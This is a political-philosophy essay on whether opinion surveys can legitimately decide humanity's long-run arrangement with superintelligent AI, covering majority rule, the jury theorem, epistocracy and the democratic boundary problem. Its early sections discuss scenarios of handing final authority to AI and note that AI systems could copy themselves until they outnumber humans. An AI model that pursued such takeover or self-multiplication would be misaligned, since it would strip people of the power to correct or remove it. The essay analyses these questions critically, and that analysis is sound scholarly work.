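# What Survey Preferences Can Legitimately Decide About Humanity's Long-Run Future with AI

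## The decision, the surveys and three roles a result can play

If AI systems become superintelligent, meaning they far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, someone will have to decide how much power those systems hold and how much humans keep. That decision could last for a very long time. Pollsters already ask the public whether superintelligence should exist, who should control it, and what place humans should have beside it. The answers are survey preferences, which are what respondents say they favour when given a particular wording and set of options. Whether a majority of such answers gives anyone the right to act on them is a question more for political philosophy than for polling.

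The choice became a public quarrel in late November 2026. On 25 November the news site Axios published a report by Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to a summary in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, its main claim was that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had come to agree that humans will and should hand over authority safely and not fight to keep it. Axios relied on unnamed sources and an old company slide with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box", and an Anthropic spokesperson disputed the portrayal, so it is unclear how many people at the company hold this view. Rivals had already objected to the idea. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected any "handover" of society to AI.

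Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit printed. He called the charge absurd. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He held that the same argument counts against government by AI. He also distinguished governing the world from doing specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and his view of automating those tasks is mixed. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observed that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate these two questions. Anyone reading a survey still has to separate them, because a respondent who would trust an AI to drive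 has not endorsed an AI government.

The journalist Anderson Cooper put the democratic complaint to Amodei on CBS's *60 Minutes* on 16 November 2025. "Nobody has voted on this," Cooper told him, and asked who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) criticised the interview three days later. Townhall's opinion column *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) quotes the exchange but misdates it to November 2026.

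### Four arrangements

A human–AI arrangement is a lasting division of power and standing between humans and advanced AI. Four of them cover most of the debate.

- Permanent human control: superintelligent AI exists and may do much of the world's work, but humans keep the final say over law, war and the AI systems themselves.
- Shared rule: humans and AI systems each hold some authority in their own right. AI systems might vote or decide certain matters alone, while humans keep others for themselves.
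- Handover to AI: AI systems hold final authority and humans live under their decisions, perhaps very comfortably. Iain Banks's Culture novels are the usual picture. In them, as the AI-critical publication Obsolete describes it, people live in abundance and freedom while godlike machines settle even the values of the society.
- No superintelligence: humanity never builds it, and enforces the ban.

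Handover is the hardest to reverse, since people who came to regret it would no longer have the power to undo it. Shared rule is nearly as hard to reverse, because humans who wanted their share back would need the AI systems to agree, and those systems could copy themselves until they outnumbered everyone else. The other two arrangements are mostly reversible, because a later generation that controls its AI can still decide to share power with it, and a generation that has not built such AI can still do so. However, a small group in command of obedient superintelligence might entrench itself permanently, though few respondents have that kind of human control in mind. A ban would also do some harm that could not be undone, such as deaths from diseases that AI might have cured. Still, a survey majority for handover, unlike one for a ban, is a majority for giving up the power to reverse the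 decision.

Surveys about what people want from advanced AI go back at least to 2017. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from 14,866 people who took a web questionnaire accompanying Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. It asked whether they wanted superintelligent AI, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of 12 future scenarios they preferred. Respondents were self-selected, so the totals describe people who came across the book or the website and were interested enough to answer. More recent polls have sampled US adults, and the Future of Life Institute reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of them want strong regulation of AI development. Answers also depend heavily on framing. The 2017 question "If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control?" assumes that it will arrive, so a respondent who would rather forbid it can only name the controller they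 mind least.

### Opinion, preference, vote, consent

This debate confuses opinions, preferences, votes and consent, and a survey measures at most the first two. Suppose a woman tells a pollster that AI will probably run most governments by 2100. That is an opinion, a belief about how things are or will be, and it can turn out to be false. When she adds that she would rather it did not, she states a preference, which means she favours one outcome over another. Later her country holds a referendum on banning superintelligence, and she votes against the ban because she distrusts the agency that would enforce it. A vote is an act that has a consequence under a rule everyone knows beforehand, and it can differ from what the voter would most like. Now suppose the ban fails, superintelligence arrives, and a later majority hands it power despite her objection. Consent is permission that a particular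 person gives, and could have refused, which makes it acceptable to do to them what would otherwise wrong them. She has not consented to the transfer of power, and has at most accepted the voting procedure that led to it.

People misread public figures on every side of the dispute when they confuse these categories. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* set Amodei's denial beside his prediction in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders". Someone can believe a prediction and dislike the outcome it describes. Elon Musk has long said that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors", which NDTV Profit reads as a warning. People make the same mistake with surveys when they report the share of respondents who expect AI to take over as though it were the share who want it to.

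Cooper remarked that nobody had voted for the change, and that nobody had got together to say they wanted it. Obsolete similarly says that no one voted for machines to replace human labour, "nor would they if given the chance". That no one voted is a fact about procedure, but the claim that no one would is a prediction about preferences. A good survey would be evidence for or against that prediction, though it could not make up for the missing vote.

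A purchase shows that a customer would rather have the product than the money it costs, given what everyone else is doing. Townhall argues that the free market is a form of democracy, so people already steer AI democratically through what they buy, even where their behaviour contradicts their stated opinions. But a lawyer who subscribes to an AI model because her competitors have one has expressed no view on whether AI systems should one day hold power over her, since no seller offers her that choice.

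### Legitimate and correct

Legitimacy is the property of a decision or decider that makes it permissible to impose the result on people who disagree. A decision is correct if it picks the best option by the right standard, whatever that is. A country could vote fairly for handover and be ruined by it. A company could secretly build a wise and kind superintelligence and install it as ruler with very good results, even though nobody had given the company the right to do so.

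Amodei's argument depends on this distinction. He claims that superior judgement does not give anyone the right to rule, whether king or machine. The argument seems sound as far as it goes. It rules out competence as a justification for an AI system or an AI company to take power, but it does not address what should happen if a majority of humans, asked fairly, wants the AI to govern. In that case democratic procedure conflicts with continued self-rule, and his post appeals to both.

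Townhall accepts the distinction but draws a different lesson. The column argues that democracy is good because it lets people consent to the power that governs them and remove it when it fails, but that it does not produce right answers. Since nobody can see the future, it concludes, voters should have no hand in deciding what the future looks like. There are two problems with using this argument against a public say over human–AI arrangements. First, the column concedes that even the most successful founders have no monopoly on foresight, so the ignorance it describes is a reason for anyone, including executives, to avoid irreversible choices. Second, it reserves for democracy the question of who holds power and how far that power reaches, which is the question a human–AI arrangement answers. On Townhall's own principle, the public might properly stay out of decisions about chatbots and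 still be entitled to decide about handover.

Surveys can be cited for either property, and the two uses need different defences. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) distinguishes two corresponding reasons to consult society. The procedural reason is that people should have a say in what affects them. The "wise crowd" reason is that many heads produce better results, but this claim is circular unless "better" is judged by some standard other than what the crowd says. So someone who cites a poll as proof that a ban is wise must explain what would make a decision wise here and why the respondents are likely to have that wisdom. Neither explanation is needed to cite the same poll as proof that the public is entitled to a ban, but one must show that the poll gave a fair say to the right people.

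### Settle, constrain, inform

A survey result can play three roles, and the figures alone never determine which.

A result settles the matter when whatever the majority favours must happen. Obsolete asks whether any public would permit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, if a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit decided the question. The result would settle the matter if a government bound itself to it in advance. A survey would do so only under a similar commitment, such as a law that licensed superintelligence as soon as 60% of a national sample approved. Few people propose such a law, but much commentary treats poll majorities as if one were in force.

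A survey result constrains a decision when it rules out some options, or requires special justification for them, and leaves the rest open. A legislature might take strong public opposition to handover as a reason to exclude it while debating the other three arrangements on their merits. In February 2026 Tegmark gave public preference this role when he urged lawmakers to turn "overwhelmingly popular red lines" on AI into law. The demand that developers wait for public buy-in before they build superintelligence also gives it this role.

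A survey result informs a decision when the deciders weigh it as evidence alongside everything else. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project convened around 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values. Obsolete calls the exercise little more than "market research" because the company alone decides whether and how to use the participants' answers. That is a fair description of informing. Asking people for advice wrongs nobody, so the description is a criticism only if the company presents their advice as authorisation. It is harder to answer Obsolete's further objection that participants could suggest how to adjust the machine, but nobody asked them whether it should exist.

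### Three choices before any count

Seth Baum argues that deciders who would rather not impose their own values cannot avoid doing so by surveying society and following the answer. He criticizes what he calls social choice ethics, the view that an AI should act on the aggregate ethical views of society, and finds it in two proposals. Under coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004, a superintelligent AI would work out what people would ideally want if they were as intelligent as it is. Under "bottom-up" ethics, an AI learns values from those around it, much as a child does. Both proposals appeal partly because they let designers leave the hard questions to everyone else.

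Baum replies that society has many aggregate views, not just one, and that which one appears depends on three prior choices.

The first is standing, or whose views count. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. It may learn to hurry, and the people who breathe the extra pollution have had no say. He cites a study that found that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how designers program such a car. When the subject is humanity's long-run future, those left out could be children (about a quarter of all people are under 15), everyone not yet born, and the AI systems themselves.

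The second is measurement, or how to find out what those with standing think. Votes, purchases, observed behaviour and surveys are all measurements, and they give different results. Baum points to a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it does not matter at all. Some of that spread reflects differences in what people were valuing, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to the method. An AI would save for distant descendants or spend everything now depending on which study it took its values from.

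The third choice is aggregation, or how to combine individual views. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, the candidate with the most votes lost because the electoral college groups votes by state. A national count of the same ballots would have elected a different president. Designers can make this choice without noticing it. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) and Slavkovik find that work on aligning AI with human values tends to rely on social aggregation, often only implicitly.

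No one can leave these choices to the process itself, either. A vote can change who votes, but only under rules that somebody set earlier. American women, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", and that the case for deferring to society is weaker than it looks. He is writing about values built into machines, but he notes that the same three choices arise whenever people combine individual views into a collective one, so a minister using an opinion poll faces them too.

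His argument counts most against abstention, because whoever commissions the survey has made ethical choices and should defend them as such. It counts less against the procedural reason. All methods require choices, but some choices are less arbitrary than others. An official who counts every adult once and publishes the questionnaire has imposed less on others than one who simply enacts her own morality, though no survey can justify its own method.

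Judging a survey result therefore starts with why a majority's preference should count at all. The next question is whether only present people have standing to answer, or also future generations and the digital minds that the decision would itself create, meaning minds that run on computers and may have interests of their own. Measurement needs several tests, because respondents may know too little to have a settled view, may have limited their wants to what they expect to get, or may prefer current conditions just because they are current, and AI systems may have shaped what they think. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, raises a worry similar to the last one, about people who manipulate society's values to bias the AI that follows those values. The next step is aggregation, since four arrangements can yield different winners from the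 same set of answers. Some philosophers would replace the answers people gave with idealized preferences, meaning what people would want with full information and careful reflection, and that proposal needs separate examination. A result that passes all these tests still needs a role, and letting it settle an irreversible choice requires a much stronger case than letting it inform one.

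## Why a majority's preference counts at all

Suppose pollsters find that 58% of a country's adults oppose handover to AI and 42% want it. Someone in the 42% can fairly ask why she should give way just because more people disagree with her. Political philosophers who defend majority rule in elections would answer that counting everyone equally is the fair way to decide, or that a large group is more likely to be right than a small one. Critics of the AI companies argue instead that people have a claim to refuse a technology that might kill or rule them. Each of these three arguments is weakened in a different way when the majority comes from a survey instead of a vote.

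### An equal say

Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from the claim that justice means advancing everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what that requires. They also understand their own interests better than other people's, and tend to mistake what suits them for what is fair. So if one group enacts its own idea of equality, everyone else has reason to suspect favouritism, even where there is none. Christiano concludes that laws must treat people as equals in ways they can see or, as Lefkowitz puts it in his *Review of The Constitution of Equality* (2009), that justice must "be seen to be done". An equal vote does this, because a citizen who loses can still check that her ballot counted for as much as anyone's. A coin toss would also treat everyone equally, but nobody's judgement would affect the result.

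The argument suits human–AI arrangements because everyone in a society has to live under the same one. A country can't put 42% of its people under AI rule and leave the rest under human rule. But Christiano also holds that a majority has no authority to take away people's democratic or basic liberal rights. Handover is therefore a hard case for him, because it would end everyone's power to vote their rulers out.

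A poll of 1,000 people reaches about one American adult in 260,000. This does not disqualify the poll, because everyone had roughly the same chance of selection. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, 2025) counts choosing people by lot among the procedures that can be properly democratic, along with voting and deliberation. But people who weren't called cannot see how the pollster treated them. The pollster chose the wording, weighted the answers to match the population and decided what to do about people who hung up. Publishing the questionnaire and the data helps, but most readers still have to trust the firm.

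Some evidence suggests that people care about visible control as well as good results. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, discuss a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss the division and change it, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may have just discovered that no better division was available, and a procedure can also feel fair without being fair. Still, the result is what we would expect if Christiano is right about publicity. Survey respondents can state their preferences, but they have no control over what happens next, and most never learn whether anyone considered their answers.

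### The jury theorem

The mathematical core of the argument that majorities tend to be right is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability, which is greater than one half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the probability that the majority is correct then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

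A majority can be right more often than any one voter. If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For *n* voters, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* larger than *n*/2, where *p* is each voter's probability of being right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. For groups the size of an opinion poll, the results are as follows.

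| Independent voters | Each is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 51% of the time | about 74% of the time |
| 10,001 | 51% | about 98% |
| 1,001 | 49% | about 26% |
| 10,001 | 49% | about 2% |

A large group magnifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong. If they are slightly less likely than a coin flip to answer a question correctly, polling enough of them makes a wrong majority answer nearly certain.

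Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Voters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake, because they have read the same reports and use the same concepts. In one classic model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. If each of the 1,001 voters in the first row has a 10% chance of copying one commentator, who is also right 51% of the time, then each voter is right with probability 0.559 when the commentator is right and 0.459 when the commentator is wrong. The majority therefore almost always agrees with the commentator. Overall, it is right about 51% of the time instead of 74%, which is hardly more often than the commentator alone.

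Misleading evidence has the same effect even when voters don't copy one another. Suppose that on 70% of questions the available evidence supports the right answer, and each voter is right with probability 0.6. On the other 30% the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.4. The average voter is right 54% of the time. If their errors were independent, 1,001 such voters would produce a correct majority more than 99% of the time, but because they share the evidence, the figure is about 70%. Adding a million voters would not raise it because, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the group cannot beat the facts". This problem matters a good deal for surveys about superintelligence, since much of what the public believes about it probably comes from a few films, headlines and company statements. The margin of error that pollsters publish accounts for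 chance in choosing respondents, but not for errors the respondents share.

The theorem also requires that a correct answer exist before anyone votes. "Could humans take power back after a handover?" has one, but "Do you favour handover?" may not. Some respondents will answer the second question by judging what would be best for everyone, and others by reporting what they would like for themselves. Adding up personal wishes measures how many people want something, and the theorem has no bearing on that. Steingrüber and Baum also point out that many people want the public to choose an AI's values because they doubt that anyone can establish the moral truth, so these people cannot easily cite a theorem about how well crowds find it.

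The theorem also doesn't favour the public over experts. Steingrüber and Baum point out that defenders of expert rule could apply it to a panel of experts. One expert who is right 80% of the time is more reliable than a majority vote of 1,001 people who are each right 51% of the time, and a majority of eleven such experts, if independent, is right about 99% of the time. But experts who trained together and work for the same three or four companies are not independent either.

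The epistemic argument is therefore a poor basis for treating the majority view in a survey on human–AI arrangements as wise. It is stronger on questions where respondents each have independent evidence, such as whether AI has made their workplaces better or worse.

### Consent to risk

Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for the South African news site Daily Maverick, quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that six people are determining the future for eight billion "without their consent". Harris adds that the heads of the top AI laboratories believe there is a 20% chance that everyone dies, and are willing to take that risk. He doesn't name them in the passage, so the figure is a secondhand report of their views. His complaint would hold even if the risk were much lower, because it is about whether the people exposed to the risk agreed to it. Similarly, a surgeon may not perform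 a promising but dangerous operation on a patient who has refused it, however good the odds.

Consent belongs to individuals, though, so it is an odd foundation for majority rule. If 58% of the patients on a ward agree to try an experimental drug, the doctor may give it only to those patients, but no one can build superintelligence for only 58% of a population. Applied strictly, the principle would give each of eight billion people a veto, and the same reasoning would let any resident of a town stop aircraft from flying over it. Vetoes can also harm people, including patients who would have lived had the technology gone ahead. A weaker version of the principle is more workable, in which everyone who must share a grave risk has a claim to a fair part in deciding whether to take it. This is close to the argument from equality, but it also puts the burden of proof on those who want to impose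 the risk, so objectors do not have to prove that it is too high.

Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising case for democratic control over an AI's values is that it would prevent illegitimate coercion. They argue that defenders of this case must show that an AI's values can coerce the people who use it, that this coercion is illegitimate, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that rule by experts could not. The first claim is the hardest to establish for today's chatbots, where coercion is doubtful because a user who dislikes one model's values can usually switch to another. Under handover, AI would govern and people would have nothing to switch to, so the claim would be easy to establish.

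Polls can support a complaint like Harris's more easily than they can answer it. If 58% of a good sample oppose handover, that is decent evidence that permission is missing. But 58% approval would not amount to permission, even from the people who approved, because they answered a stranger's question without being told that anyone would act on the answer.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

Leaving the choice to people who understand AI would be a form of "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) contains the best-known reply to it. Estlund grants that some people know more than others about what a society should do, but he denies that this entitles them to rule, just as a doctor's knowledge does not entitle her to force treatment on a patient of sound mind. He argues that anyone who claims authority over others needs a justification that all of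 them could accept without being unreasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejects epistocracy because nobody can identify competence beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. An examination that selected well-informed voters might also select people with the same blind spots, and the examiners might well share them.

Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) makes the strongest case on the other side. Brennan asks us to imagine jurors who ignore the evidence, or who convict a defendant because they dislike people like him. The defendant could lose his liberty or his life, so he has a right to a competent jury, and selecting the jurors fairly does not make up for their failings. Brennan argues that an electorate also makes high-stakes decisions for people who cannot escape them, including the minority who voted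 the other way, children and foreigners, so these people too have a right to competent decision-makers who act in good faith. Estlund's question then applies to the majority as well. If the knowledgeable must justify their power over everyone else, an ignorant majority must justify its power over the minority, and a reasonable person could surely object to that too.

Estlund answers that equal voting ranks nobody above anybody else, and so needs less justification. This helps explain why no individual voter wrongs me by having a vote. It is less convincing about the majority as a whole, which has a great deal of power over me and may use it badly. Brennan seems right that a fair count does not by itself give authority to a decision made by people who gave it no attention.

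This does not mean that AI experts should choose instead. Engineers can be excellent at predicting how a model will behave but no better than a nurse or a farmer at judging whether humans should stay in charge of their own affairs. Many of them would also become very rich if the decision favoured building the technology. No one has a track record of choosing human–AI arrangements, so there is no good way to test for competence at it. If nobody is competent to impose such an arrangement, Brennan's principle counts as much against experts imposing one as against a majority doing so.

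Brennan and Estlund would probably largely agree on how much an ordinary opinion poll should count. Even Brennan's bad jurors sat through a trial before deciding, whereas poll respondents need not have heard any evidence. Estlund defends democracy partly because he thinks citizens who argue with one another in public will decide better than chance, and a ten-minute questionnaire involves no argument. How much respondents know is a question to test later.

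### What a vote has and a survey lacks

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal think the public should decide whether anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive task. In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), they welcome AI companies' efforts to gather public views but insist that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". Whoever accepts the inputs has already set the agenda and decided where to allow them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) makes a similar complaint about existing participation schemes. In most of them, participants are never asked whether anyone should use AI at all in a field such as child protection.

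Governments also write loaded referendum questions, but their opponents can attack the wording before anyone votes. The public doesn't see a pollster's wording until the results are published. A well-run vote has several other features that an ordinary survey lacks.

- Public contest. Each side campaigns, and the other side has time to answer. A survey respondent hears the question once and replies within seconds.
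- Notice. Citizens know the date of a vote weeks or months ahead and can read, argue and change their minds before it. Respondents find out when the phone rings.
- Equal opportunity to take part. Every eligible citizen may vote, and nobody may insist on being polled. Surveys have a real advantage here as well, since a good sample includes many people who would have stayed at home on polling day.
- Responsibility for the result. Voters know that they and their neighbours will have to live with what they choose. Someone who tells a pollster to ban superintelligence may mean it, or may just be annoyed with technology companies, and it costs her nothing either way.
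- A way to undo it. Voters can remove a government at the next election or press it to repeal a law. Respondents have no procedure for withdrawing an answer, though a pollster may ask again. (A vote for an irreversible arrangement would lack this feature too.)

A careful pollster can make up for some of this by publishing the questions in advance, letting both camps correct them, and giving respondents time and briefing material. But a poll still doesn't give every citizen a right to take part, and its result binds nobody unless a government has already committed to it.

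### Whether AI needs its own democratic procedures

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that AI does not create a demand for legitimation that would justify the extra participation, and that the new procedures would duplicate existing structures of government. In his view, they would also take up resources, which leads to injustice, and would be morally short-sighted, creating oversights of their own. He also considers them the wrong remedy for the injustices, such as discriminatory algorithms, that prompted the call. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

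According to Wielinga and Buijsman, Himmelreich accepts that anything with a pervasive impact on people's lives needs democratic legitimation. But he holds that AI never has such an impact by itself, because it always works inside an institution that already has the power. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines could not exist without their algorithms. Those are fair examples, but handover is a much clearer one, because the AI system would be the government, with no institution above it to answer for it. Himmelreich's claim is plausible for a bank's credit-scoring model, but it does not apply to the arrangements at issue here.

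Against the objection that asking the public directly duplicates the legislature's work, Wielinga and Buijsman argue that ordinary legislation leaves too much undecided. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text would not mean that the public had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. By the same reasoning, citizens who elected a parliament on tax and housing have not chosen a human–AI arrangement. Yet the duplication objection is stronger against a survey than against a referendum. A working legislature can already hold the debate and pass the law, and 1,000 telephone interviews give it no new power.

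The time and money needed to take part are a bigger problem for citizens' assemblies and committees than for polls. Himmelreich worries that the people who suffer most from AI have the least of both, so participation favours those who are already comfortable. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to govern AI systems rather than help design them. A survey takes a few minutes, so it largely avoids the problem, though only by requiring very little of people. Wielinga and Buijsman think participation would help with biased algorithms if oppressed groups had effective representation, but they allow that better remedies may exist. They also warn that majority voting alone can leave minorities unheard, so they are not arguing for simply acting on the 58%.

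*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions but concedes that democratization may have real drawbacks. A similar view of Himmelreich's objections seems right. They are a good reason not to consult the public about every algorithm, but only a weak reason to exclude the public from a decision about who rules.

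### Faster horses

A more popular objection is that the public cannot judge a technology it has never seen. A Townhall column cites a remark often attributed to Henry Ford, that if he had asked people what they wanted, they would have said faster horses. The column adds that fear tends to outweigh everything else, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing.

Ford, if he said it, was talking about designing a product. His customers did not need to foresee the car, because once it existed they could look at it and decline to buy one. Nobody will be able to inspect handover and then decline it. Voting on one decision also does not commit a society to voting on every invention. Lazar and Pascal give the example of human cloning, where societies chose to slow or stop development and biology continued.

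The objection is also wrong about what the public would be judging. The question is who should hold power, which the column itself leaves to voters. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) draws the same line for automated decision systems, and leaves the technical work to experts. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that even choosing which machine intelligence is worth building is a political and social question, which AI researchers risk mistaking for a technical one. Zimmermann likewise argues, in a piece published by the Berlin journalism centre Publix, that good collective decisions about AI need more than technical expertise. Most adults have had employers, landlords and governments they could not get rid of, and that experience is relevant to whether they should accept a ruler nobody can remove.

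Unfamiliarity still weakens some answers. A respondent who says humans should keep the power to dismiss whoever governs them is drawing on things she knows about. If she also says she prefers shared rule to permanent human control, that answer deserves less weight, because she is relying on one-line descriptions to compare two societies that have never existed.

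## Who should be asked: present people and future generations

The 58% who oppose handover in the earlier example all live in one country, but handover would put everyone on Earth under AI rule. Pollsters in a neighbouring country might find 58% in favour, and neither majority would have an obvious claim to prevail. Democratic theorists call those entitled to take part in a decision the demos, and the question of who belongs to it the boundary problem.

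Gustaf Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* uses the Good Friday Agreement, the peace settlement for Northern Ireland, to illustrate the problem. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each held a referendum on it, while people in Great Britain had a say only through their government. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, and an Irish nationalist would have called that boundary arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats, and more voting would not have resolved their disagreement about who should vote.

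### Whelan's regress

The political theorist Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic theory cannot itself settle disputes about who may vote. Suppose a government plans a referendum on handover, and people disagree about whether foreigners may vote. The government could first hold a referendum on that question, but someone would have to decide who may vote in that one, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that defenders of democratic theory should claim less for it.

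Arrhenius replies that Whelan assumes without proof that a vote must decide who belongs. Utilitarians believe we should maximise well-being, but none of them thinks this principle determines what well-being is. Similarly, a democrat can hold that the people a decision affects should have a say in it, and identify them by studying its consequences. Arrhenius treats democracy here as an ideal about the fair distribution of power, which we can use to judge real procedures even though none of them fully meets it.

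This solves the logical puzzle, but someone still has to apply the standard, and people will disagree about which effects matter. Arrhenius acknowledges this in a footnote, suggesting that a vote on what counts as being affected should ideally include everyone, which is impossible in practice. A pollster who samples one country therefore has to justify that choice.

### Affected or bound

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose relevant interests a decision affects should have influence over it. Arrhenius's version gives people more influence the more they stand to gain or lose. He notes that Icelanders should have no say in the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but might have a legitimate interest in the teachers' use of hairspray if it destroyed the ozone layer. The Danes had hardly any democratic influence over where Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant, though all of Copenhagen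 lies within 40 kilometres of it, just across the water.

Robert Nozick objected that the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it would let other people run our lives. If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius answers that people can have influence without having a vote. The suitors may plead their case, but the woman can ignore it, and she has a veto.

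David Miller's subtler objection is that if one policy would hurt a group and the alternative would leave it alone, we seem to need to know which policy will be chosen before we can tell whether the group belongs in the demos. The reply is that a person's stake is the difference between how the options would affect her, so she has it whichever one is chosen. Someone who would lose her political rights under handover has a stake in the choice even if her government bans superintelligence.

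It is harder to say how likely an effect must be to entitle someone to a say. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, point out that any complete version of the principle must choose between actual, probable and possible effects. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, report that Robert Goodin would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Arrhenius suggests, as one solution, scaling people's influence to their probability of being affected, which would leave most people with almost no say in most decisions.

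The rival all-subjected principle gives a say to all those, and only those, who are bound by a decision. It fits the phrase "government by the governed", and its supporters expect it to keep electorates roughly as they are. Whether it would depends on what "bound" means. Anyone who broke South African law while in South Africa could be prosecuted there, so in one sense that law binds everyone on Earth. Ludvig Beckman has proposed a narrower reading, in which a law binds a person only if it imposes duties on her and its enforcers can coerce her. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that even the most credible reading has serious difficulties, and that the principle works best as one part of the all-affected principle.

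Miller rejects both principles. According to *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), Miller thinks theorists should ask what political equality and solidarity require, and should separate the question of who takes part from the questions of whom the decisions apply to and what the group may decide. This separation helps in interpreting polls, because American adults may be the right people to decide American taxes and still have no authority to choose a human–AI arrangement for the world.

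### One country's poll on everyone's future

The two principles agree about some decisions a national poll might address and disagree about others.

| Decision | Who has a claim under the all-affected principle | Who has a claim under the all-subjected principle |
|---|---|---|
| A US law forbids American companies to build superintelligence | Everyone, because foreigners may lose its benefits or escape its risks | People under US law |
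| A treaty bans superintelligence worldwide | Everyone | Everyone in the countries that enforce it |
| Governments hand final authority over the world to AI | Everyone | Everyone |
| A company builds superintelligence where no law forbids it | Everyone | Nobody outside the company, because the decision does not yet bind them |

The last row is a reason not to use the all-subjected principle alone. Under that principle, people outside the company would be entitled to a say only once the AI began to govern them, and by then they might be unable to exercise it.

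America's roughly 260 million adults are about 3% of humanity, so on either principle a US majority cannot decide whether to hand over the whole world. Fung and Gray discuss a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. They ask us to suppose that Americans expected to benefit and fully supported him. People elsewhere would still suffer worse storms, and American approval would not address their objections. As with consent to risk, a national poll is better evidence of objection than of permission.

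In a paper in Bowman's volume, Goodin argues that drawing electorates by territory made sense when people mostly affected their neighbours. Now that we regularly affect people far away, the same reasoning supports giving them a vote too. For surveys about human–AI arrangements, this suggests a worldwide sample in proportion to population, in which Indian and Chinese respondents would together make up about a third. Such a survey would be expensive, and people in some countries might not answer freely. A government can still reasonably use a national poll to learn what its citizens want it to do.

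### People who do not exist yet

If a human–AI arrangement lasts, most of the people who live under it will be born after it is chosen. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Torbjörn Tännsjö sets out the problem this raises for the principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. Our decisions affect future people, who cannot take part, so the principle must be wrong or at least utopian. He does not think that including only the people who are available would repair it, because this would bias the decision in their favour, and those left out may have the most at stake.

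The usual reply is that proxies can take part on behalf of future people, as parents and trustees do for children. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed this in 1983, and later writers suggested reserving seats in legislatures for future generations. Tännsjö objects that a proxy cannot represent people who will never be able to hold that proxy responsible.

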